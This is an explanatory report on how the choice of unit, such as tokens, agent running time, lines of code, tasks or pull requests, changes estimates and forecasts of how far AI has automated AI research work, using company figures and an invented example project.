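# How the unit of measurement shapes forecasts of AI automating research work

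## What is being forecast and what a unit of measurement decides

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI models by choosing research questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The companies that do this work hand a growing part of it to their own models, and forecasters try to estimate when the models could do all of it. Putting a number on this requires choosing what to count, and lines of code, finished tasks, hours of human work and whole projects give very different answers. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May 2026. Four months later, the company put the share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" at 26%, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).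 The two figures don't contradict each other, because they are in different units.

### The work, and why people forecast its automation

Nobody has a standard list of the activities that make up AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the two main research jobs at most leading AI companies. It reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it doesn't crash, hunt for bugs and assemble datasets. In practice the jobs overlap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work by stage: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running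 them and analysing the results. It counts writing code as part of design, while *When AI Builds AI* would count it as engineering.

Which work counts as AI R&D is also a choice. Toner and colleagues include the design of better chips when it improves AI, but treat fundraising, hiring and office management as outside the core, though no company could do research without them. Chan and colleagues explicitly include safety and security research. The denominator in "the share of AI R&D that AI does" therefore depends on whose definition one uses.

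Forecasts about automating other jobs are mostly about wages and employment. AI R&D attracts forecasters because the systems it produces can themselves do AI R&D. If a model speeds up the research that produces its successor, the successor can speed up the next round by more. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" in this way. The current term for the end point is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI repeats a similar aim, to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. OpenAI also reports that it has reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries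 out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Experts disagree on whether the loop would keep speeding up. At the workshop, one group expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people. Another expected slower progress that levels off, because some tasks are hard to automate, computing power runs short, or each round of research yields too little to power the next. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance. Someone who expects fast progress can point to the rising share of tasks that AI can do, but someone who expects a plateau can answer that AI has taken over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and grade, so a rising share only means that the plateau is closer.

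Much of that argument is about units. The share of tasks already automated is evidence about the remaining tasks only if they resemble the automated ones, and we can't tell from a count alone whether they do.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Discussions of AI R&D automation often mix up four things: what AI can do, how much of the work it does, how much more people get done with it, and how fast AI models improve.

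Researchers test what AI can do by giving a model problems from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, and recording how often it succeeds. These results come early, since a model has to be able to do a job before anyone can usefully hand the job over. But benchmarks mostly lack the vague objectives, long timescales and interdependent projects of real research. Chan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

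Outsiders mostly cannot see how much of a company's work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this share, along with figures on their use of computing power and on how well they oversee their agents (AI models that carry out work over many steps, using tools such as a code editor). The share depends on the workplace as well as the model's abilities. AI may do less of the work than it could because staff don't trust it or because it fits badly with the company's tools.

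Uplift is how many times more work people get done with AI than without it. Measuring it requires estimating how the same people would have done the same work unaided, which is difficult when AI leads them to do work they wouldn't otherwise have done. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, it asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much output, which the company thinks was somewhat too high. One of Anthropic's examples shows why the restriction matters. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic lists this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the company benefited from the fixes themselves but saved hardly any human time. Counting the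 four years as labour saved would therefore greatly overstate the uplift.

Surveys can also miss real uplift. Chan and colleagues note that once AI has completely taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and so leave the gain out of their answers.

The pace of progress is how fast AI models improve, compared with an earlier period. The argument about an intelligence explosion is about this pace, which is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure it inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main finding, as AP (2026) reported it, was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 times, which is barely any change, to 2.9 times,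 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

None of these quantities can substitute for another. OpenAI reported steep growth in its researchers' use of agents but warns that the overall pace of progress likely won't keep up, because research has many potential bottlenecks (parts of the work that have not sped up and so limit the speed of the whole). A measure can also understate progress. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, objected that its argument overlooked the chance of AI R&D speeding up substantially before full automation. A company could be well short of 100% on any measure of AI's share and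 already be progressing much faster. The number of researchers a company employs is also a poor guide. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable for as long as some essential activity still needs a person, so a company could automate heavily and keep hiring.

### From a measurement to a date

Most forecasts of automated AI research are made by fitting a trend to a measured quantity, picking a level at which AI research would count as automated, and reading off the date when the trend reaches it. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two well-known examples. (O\*NET is the standard database of American jobs and their tasks.) The essay *Situational Awareness* extends "effective compute", roughly computing power adjusted for better algorithms, five years ahead to the level of an automated AI researcher. The scenario *AI 2027* uses METR's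 time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes with a given probability. It extends that trend to a "superhuman coder", and from there forecasts the automation of AI R&D.

The choices of what to measure and what outcome to forecast matter at least as much as the trend line between them, which tends to get the attention. The measured quantity is a proxy. Epoch AI points out that the tasks behind the time horizon leave out a lot of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. It calls the danger of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting". OpenAI describes a similar problem with its own data. The amount of code its teams produce is easy to collect but hard to interpret, while a measure closer to research progress, such as how often agents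 succeed at what researchers ask of them, is harder to build and validate.

The last part of a forecast is the threshold, and forecasters often have little evidence for where to set it. Epoch AI says that one has to go on "vibes" to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the best human researchers. The threshold can instead be a share of tasks, but it is unclear that the right share is 100%. Some tasks exist only because people do the research. In Epoch AI's example, AI systems with other ways of passing on information might never need to write a memo of key takeaways. New tasks may also appear that are on nobody's list. Thresholds are difficult even for people with inside access who are assessing current models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from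 its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Another problem with waiting for data is that some of it may arrive very late. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from software engineering, through conducting experiments and generating ideas, up to strategy and leadership. Full automation requires automating the highest tasks in this order, and Toner and colleagues suspect that little evidence of progress on them will appear until shortly before full automation. A trend based on the lower tasks would then predict when those tasks will be automated, rather than when all research will be.

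### What comes with the choice of a unit

A unit is the item that someone counts when measuring automation, such as a line of code, a task or a project. Choosing a unit settles four things about the estimate, often without anyone having deliberately decided them.

Units differ in granularity, or how finely they divide the work, and this can vary a great deal even among lists of "tasks". In O\*NET, one task for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's own list has over sixty tasks, at the level of watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI splits a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This makes the list more useful, but it also creates more entries for the parts of the job where AI advances unevenly,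 so a count of entries would give those parts more weight.

Another is the weight, meaning how much each unit counts towards the total. Tasks can count equally or in proportion to the hours a person needs for them. Measuring in lines of code sets the weights implicitly, because each piece of work counts in proportion to the amount of code it produces.

A forecast also has to define what counts as AI's work. Suppose a researcher describes a problem, an agent writes a solution, and the researcher sends it back twice before accepting it. The agent would get all the credit if the measure were lines written, but none if it had to finish unaided. Cases like this are common. OpenAI found that a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight human hours.

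Finally, each unit leaves something out. Thinking about a problem on the way home produces no code or tokens, and time-tracking software cannot record it. Exclusions can also be deliberate. The figure above for Claude's share of the code excludes scripts and experimental code that never reach Anthropic's products, and the company's leaders have quoted a higher figure because they included that code.

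### An invented project, measured seven ways

The effect is easiest to see when the unit changes but the work stays the same. The following project and all its figures are invented.

A researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data improves a small language model. Without AI, the project would take 80 hours, or two working weeks. With help from agents, it takes the researcher 44 hours.

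| Part of the project | Human hours without AI | Human hours with AI | Tasks done by AI | Lines of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing | 16 | 16 | 0 of 2 | no lines |
| Coding | 32 | 8 | 10 of 12 | 3,800 of 4,000 |
| Running | 12 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 200 of 200 |
| Analysis | 16 | 14 | 1 of 4 | 300 of 300 |
| Writing up | 4 | 2 | 1 of 2 | no lines |
| Total | 80 | 44 | 15 of 24 | 4,300 of 4,500 |

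The project can also be measured in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads or writes. The agents process 30 million tokens during the project, and the researcher types 60,000.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30,000,000 of 30,060,000 | 99.8% |
| Lines of code | 4,300 of 4,500 | 96% |
| Tasks, all counting equally | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
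| Tasks, weighted by original hours | 41.7 of 80 | 52% |
| Human time saved | 36 of 80 | 45% |
| Uplift | 80 divided by 44 | 1.8 times |
| Projects done without a human | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Every row is correct, yet someone could use different rows to claim either that AI had almost taken over this research or that it had not automated a single project.

The token figure is nearly useless for distinguishing between situations. If the agents had processed only half as much text, their share would still be 99.6%. Lines of code are slightly more informative, but they leave out choosing, designing and writing up, which took a quarter of the original hours and involve no code. Coding therefore gets more weight, making up 89% of the lines compared with 40% of the hours and half of the tasks. AI's share rises with that weight because the agents do best at coding.

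We can weight the tasks by hours if we assume that the tasks within each part are equally long. A coding task is then worth 2 hours 40 minutes and a task in choosing and designing is worth 8 hours. The ten coding tasks, three running tasks, one analysis task and one writing task that AI did add up to 41.7 of the 80 hours, or 52%. A practical advantage of this weighting is that AI's share doesn't change when the same work is split into more tasks. If every coding task were split into two equal halves, AI's share would stay at 52% by hours but rise from 62.5% to 69% with tasks counted equally.

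AI did tasks worth 52% of the hours but saved only 45%, because the researcher had to direct and check it. If the nine tasks that stayed with the researcher took as long as before, they account for 38.3 of the 44 hours, and the other 5.7 went on supervising the agents, which explains the whole gap. Less reliable agents would widen the gap, and with bad enough ones the work could take longer than it would without AI, even if the share of tasks they did stayed the same.

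Uplift and time saved are the same measurement in two forms, since saving 45% of the time means working 1.8 times as fast. However, the same gain in time saved raises uplift much more at the upper end. Going from 45% to 55% saved raises uplift from 1.8 to 2.2, while going from 85% to 95% raises it from under 7 to 20.

The zero in the last row depends almost entirely on what counts as done by AI. The project fails the test because a person chose the question and designed the experiment, among other things. If a project counted as AI's when AI did more than half of its tasks, the figure would go from 0% to 100%, because a unit this large allows no value in between.

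Leaving work out of the measurement can change the result just as much. A company that treated choosing and designing as management, and measured only the work that followed, would report 56% of the time saved and an uplift of 2.3 for the same two weeks.

Neither table measures the pace of progress. The researcher has 36 hours free, but whether AI models improve any faster depends on how those hours are used, whether there is computing power for another experiment, and whether the question was worth asking. The hours do show where the remaining work is concentrated. Choosing and designing took a fifth of the researcher's time without AI and takes more than a third of it now. OpenAI expects the same shift in real research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In its records, high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what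 the agents write.

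## Tokens, spending and agent running time

Tokens, dollars of AI usage and hours of agent running time measure how much AI effort goes into the work, regardless of the results. OpenAI's update of 18 November 2026 lists agent usage under "Inputs", and code and experiments under "Outputs". A company that runs its own models can collect token counts, spending and running times with little extra work, because its servers already count tokens to bill customers and the software around an agent logs when it starts and stops. The company doesn't have to interview staff, decide where one task ends and the next begins, or judge the quality of the results.

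### Usage inside OpenAI

The main published figures come from OpenAI's post of 6 September 2026, *Research acceleration*. At the start of the year, the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

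Tunguz, an investor, puts median spending at $14 a day in late March, which implies that it grew about 43-fold in under five months. This is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

OpenAI calculated these amounts at API prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens. Fortune (2026) described them as "computing costs", but The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays to run the agents. If OpenAI cut its API prices, the amounts would fall without any change in how people work.

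OpenAI measures running time in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent running. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and explains that the total includes subagents, which other agents launch to handle part of a job.

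OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would mean that AI does 76% of the work (3.1 parts out of 4.1) only if an agent achieved as much in an hour as a researcher does, and running times don't measure that. Agents also have more hours available. An agent that never stopped would run for 168 hours a week, or 21 eight-hour workdays, while a person works five. That is 4.2 agent-workdays per human workday, so OpenAI's 3.1 is equivalent to less than one continuously running agent per person.

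OpenAI also counts experiments. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and August was the highest month since tracking began in January 2025. This count measures research more directly than a token count does, since people usually run an experiment to find something out. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but also that the company's computing power has grown a lot since 2025. An experiment needs someone to set it up and chips to run it on, so more chips per researcher could raise the count even if agents contributed nothing. Separating the two effects would require comparing teams or periods with the same computing power per person.

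### Planning takes few tokens

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by kind of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of the total.

Planning may well be the part of research that AI has not automated, but its small share of tokens is poor evidence for this, because a decision takes few tokens whoever makes it. In the invented project above, the researcher chose the question and designed the experiment, and the agents processed 30 million tokens. If an agent had also done the planning and written twenty pages of plans, it would have added roughly 15,000 tokens. Automating planning entirely would therefore have raised its share of the tokens from zero to only 0.05%.

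Planning can be important even if it uses a small share of the tokens. Choosing the question and designing the work took 16 of the project's 80 original hours, and a bad question would have wasted most of the 30 million tokens.

A large share of planning tokens would be more informative. An agent that worked through a hundred possible research directions before recommending one would use a great many tokens, so a surge in planning tokens would suggest that researchers had started to delegate some of this work. For now, the better evidence that people still do the planning is OpenAI's statement that people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI could measure any change by counting decisions and recording whether a person or an agent made each one.

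OpenAI can compare the tokens agents use for technical help with how often researchers ask colleagues for it. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for support. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Token counts alone would show only that agents produced a lot of technical help, but the drop in requests to colleagues is evidence that this help replaced human work.

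### Why usage is a poor measure of work done

Failed attempts use tokens too. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and someone reruns it until it succeeds, a finished task takes 1/*p* attempts on average. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per task, and one that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would therefore cut token use by more than a third for the same finished work, so a drop in usage can mean that the agents have improved. This matters because failure is common. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours without help.

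The number of tokens needed for a single attempt can also rise or fall from one model to the next. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an example from Epoch AI in which one model needed 43 million output tokens to reach a certain score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and another model eight months later needed 5 million. But people rarely keep using AI for the same problems at the same level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, even as any given level became cheaper to reach, because newer models are larger and use more tokens.

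Totals also depend heavily on a few people. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), Codex accounts for over 85% of the average employee's output tokens, and ChatGPT for the rest. Across the company, Codex's share is 99.8%. The company-wide share is higher because heavy Codex users generate far more tokens than other employees, and so count for more in the total. A company's token use could therefore double because a small group started running agents overnight, while most researchers worked as before. Reporting the median and the 90th percentile, as OpenAI did in September, at least shows the gap between typical and heavy users.

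Total computing power can also stay steady while the work it is used for changes. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed.

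Another problem with spending is that prices fall very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

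At that rate, a company that spent the same amount two years in a row could buy 13 times as much work of the same quality in the second year. If it halved its spending, it could still buy more than six times as much. Spending in dollars can therefore stay flat or fall during rapid automation.

Correcting for falling prices is not simple. The median OpenAI researcher's usage rose 43-fold in about four and a half months. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would have fallen by a factor of about 2.6 over that period, and adjusted growth would be more than 100-fold. But this assumes that researchers kept buying work of the same quality as its price fell, when they may have switched to newer, more expensive models. The rate of decline also varies. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, and that they fell much faster just after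 a model first reached a given score than two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and nobody has published a price index for AI research tasks.

### Three meanings of "hours"

Reports on AI automation use hours to measure how long an agent runs, how long a skilled person would need for the same task without AI, and how long a person is busy when using AI. These three times can differ greatly for the same task.

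In another invented example, a researcher asks an agent to rewrite a set of tests, which would take a skilled person six hours. The agent runs for 50 minutes and launches four subagents that run for 30 minutes each. The researcher spends 10 minutes writing the request and 25 minutes checking the result.

| What the hours measure | This task | With a model twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 2 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
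| Time a skilled person would need without AI | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Time the researcher is busy | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |

If work is measured in agent-workdays, a model that completes the same tasks twice as fast would appear to do half as much. This could happen in practice because companies sell the same model at different speeds. For example, Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version.

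OpenAI and Anthropic measure running time differently. OpenAI adds together the hours of agents working in parallel, which is how the top 1% of daily users inside the company could regularly reach more than 60 agent-hours in a day by June 2026. Running several agents is no longer unusual outside the company either. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more at once at some point each week. Anthropic measures the clock time of a turn, which lasts from when its coding agent Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Splitting a job among subagents can shorten a turn while leaving the summed hours unchanged or even increasing them.

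Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

A forecaster would therefore see no trend in the median but a near doubling of the longest turns in three months. Continued doubling at that pace would produce 12-hour turns by January 2027, but by mid-February the longest turns had become somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users had doubled since January and partly because people had returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation involves a change in the model's abilities. The earlier rise wasn't purely a matter of ability either, because it continued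 smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one. Anthropic thinks that growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed.

Anthropic warns against directly comparing these turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, can complete tasks of nearly five hours half of the time. The turn lengths are much shorter, but METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task. The same source can also report both running times and estimates of human time. The OpenAI post that reports 60 agent-hours a day also says that, by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated the human times from transcripts, and OpenAI calls the results directional rather than exact.

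Human working time is the hardest of the three to get from logs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week on the tool. Those hours may include both hard work and waiting, and they don't measure time saved.

### What usage figures are good for

Despite these problems, usage figures are available early, since researchers have to start using agents before the agents can change how much research gets done. They can also show precisely when a change happened, such as when the total running time of OpenAI's agents overtook human labour in June. A survey in August would have relied on people's memories of how they worked in the spring, when the median researcher's usage was a small fraction of its August level. Logs avoid that problem, but they are comparable over time only if their coverage stays the same. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all usage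 because the tools change so quickly, and if it started logging a tool that researchers already used, the added usage would look like growth.

Token usage is most conclusive when it is zero, because agents can't be doing a part of research if they use no tokens on it. High usage only shows that people are trying to use agents for that work, and perhaps that the company considers the results worth the computing power.

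Extrapolating the growth is riskier. Usage that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but the industry's capacity to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year, according to an estimate by Jason Li listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppose a company's capacity grows at the industry's rate, and its researchers start out using 1% of it and double their usage every month. They would need all of it after about eight months, leaving nothing for customers. Growth in usage would have to slow by then even if the agents were still improving as fast as before, so a forecaster could easily mistake a shortage of chips for a limit on what AI can do.

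## Lines of code, commits and software releases

Tokens and running time measure the inputs to AI-assisted work, while the most common measures of output count code at one of several stages. A developer or an agent writes lines of code and groups related changes into a commit, a recorded step that others can undo. One or more commits make up a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. If reviewers accept the change, it becomes part of the main version. From time to time, the project's owners package that version as a numbered release, which people may or may not use. AI has a very large effect on the number of lines and a much smaller one on the number of releases, so an estimate of automation depends heavily on the stage measured.

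### The share of code that AI writes

Companies usually report the percentage of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was over 80% of lines merged to production, counting only lines it could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's code and because the remaining lines include code generated automatically by other software. In October, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). "Contributions" may include more than merged production code, so part of the rise since May may come from a broader definition.

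The AI-written share of Google's new code tripled in a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports a figure from Microsoft's chief executive for "some projects", and targets at Meta for a different quantity, the share of code changes that agents assist with. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of programmers in general by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits on GitHub, the main website for sharing and developing code.

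| Whose code | What counts | Date | Share from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged production lines traced to Claude | May 2026 | over 80% |
| Anthropic | Code contributions | September 2026 | over 90% |
| Google | New code | October 2024 | 25% |
| Google | New code | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| Google | New code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Microsoft | Code in some projects | April 2025 | 20–30% |
| 1,149 survey respondents | Code that AI wrote or significantly assisted | 2025 | 42% |
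| GitHub users in the US | Python functions | 2025 estimate | 29% |

These percentages are not a reliable way to rank the organisations. Google has not said publicly whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or whole changes. Sonar's respondents estimated their own share, and the survey counts code in full even if AI only assisted with it. Public records give even lower numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests in the repositories (project folders) of AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. But AI often leaves no trace, because developers can commit what it wrote under their own names.

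Whether a well-known forecast came true also depends on which code is counted. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and he later said that this was "absolutely true" at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed this and estimated that AI wrote only about 50% of the merged lines across the company, although a minority of teams had a much higher share. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run only once.

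The forecast was therefore about right for Anthropic if throwaway scripts count, and wrong if only merged code does. It was far too high for programmers in general, since Sonar's respondents put AI's share of code at less than half for the whole of 2025. Later reports don't settle whether the forecast was right, because they switch between definitions. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reports that the company claimed more than 90% in January 2026. Anthropic's figure for May used a stricter definition and was over 80%, so Claude's share would appear to fall during the spring if the published numbers were plotted in order.

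### Why the share says little near 100%

AI's share of code cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off no matter how fast the work is changing. If people write as many lines as before and AI adds the rest, an AI share of 50% means twice as much code in total, 90% means ten times as much, and 99% means a hundred times as much. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore be a tenfold increase in output, but a chart of the share would show a gain of only nine points.

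A share of 90% is also possible without any extra code, if AI only writes what people would have written themselves. The figures from GitHub suggest that such replacement is common. If all the AI-written functions in the US had been additional, a 29% share would mean 41% more code. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by only 3.6%. They measured output in code contributions instead of functions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for most of the AI-written code to have been additional.

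The share of Google's code written by AI rose by 25 percentage points in the year to autumn 2025 and by another 25 in roughly the next six months. A straight line through the last two figures would reach 100% around October 2026. Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that month that the percentage had lost its relevance and that the company now tracks productivity and quality. Even if the trend had held, reaching 100% would have meant only that people at Google had stopped typing code, which is a small part of automating their jobs.

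### Lines per engineer

Output per engineer has no ceiling, so it can keep rising after the share has levelled off. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to Infobae, the October filing said that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the two figures measured the same thing, output would have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, after taking about a year and a half to grow eightfold.

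Differences in the baseline explain little of this jump. The introduction to Anthropic's essay compares the second quarter with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so including 2025 raises the baseline. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level. Eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level, far short of 45 times.

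The change in what the company counted matters more. The earlier figure counts code merged by a typical engineer, while the later one counts code contributed per engineer, which may be an average. A few people running many agents could greatly raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output. Newer models may also have caused a real jump. Since the published figures don't separate these possibilities, a forecaster shouldn't treat the step from 8 to 45 as a growth rate.

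The multiples are also hard to reconcile with the shares. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% amounts to 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. With 45 times as much code and a share of 90%, the remainder would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. People are unlikely to type several times as much code now as they did before they had agents, and one employee whom Anthropic quotes had written none for about five months. Much of the remainder is therefore probably automatically generated code or Claude's work that the company failed to trace. If people at Anthropic still typed as much as in 2024, the third-quarter multiple of 45 would imply that Claude wrote about 98% of the code.

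Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity and not quality. The median estimate in the company's staff survey was about half as large. The company says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which makes deliberate padding less of a concern.

Even if every line were as useful as before, writing more lines per engineer would not speed up research proportionally. In the invented project from the first section, coding took 32 of the 80 hours. If coding became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, the project would take 52 hours, an uplift of 1.5 times. Making coding 45 times as fast would raise the uplift only to 1.6, because the other 48 hours would remain.

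### Pull requests and a target to double them

A pull request is closer to finished work than a line of code is, because it is supposed to contain a complete change. Some of the best early evidence came from randomised field experiments that gave some developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time only suggested code as the developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026), found that access raised the number of completed tasks, measured in pull requests, by roughly 26%. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates agents that can write a whole pull request.

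*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm as it adopted such agents. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. In the records of 802 developers, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

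A target like this can distort the count, because a developer can double the number of pull requests by splitting a 60-line change in two. He and colleagues looked for signs of splitting and found instead that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and very small ones became less common. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The timing is also evidence against gaming, since most of the increase came after each developer started using AI and the count changed little when the company announced its target. But these checks can't show how much the additional code was worth.

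It is also unclear how much of the doubling was due to AI. The study's main estimate, a 1.46-fold increase, comes from comparing how output changed for developers who used AI and for colleagues who did not use it in the same months. This method excludes anything that affected everyone at once, including AI tools that the whole company shared. He et al. conclude that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5, if it caused none of the company-wide increase, and 2.09, if it caused all of it.

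Other companies may well gain less, because this one put no limits on spending for AI tools and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A company whose researchers mostly write new code for experiments could therefore gain more than one whose engineers maintain an old training system, even with the same agents.

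The choice of unit matters even within this one company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. By the end of that period, the company labeled around 90% of pull requests as attributable to AI. A forecaster who had only the spending figures or the labels would have expected a much larger increase in output.

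### What it means to accept a change

Merging used to be a sign that another person had reviewed and approved the code. At the company with the target, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests had tripled while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

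Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They reversed about 1.4 times as many changes per developer, but the number of pull requests grew faster. Counting reversals misses problems that take longer to appear, such as code that works but is hard to maintain.

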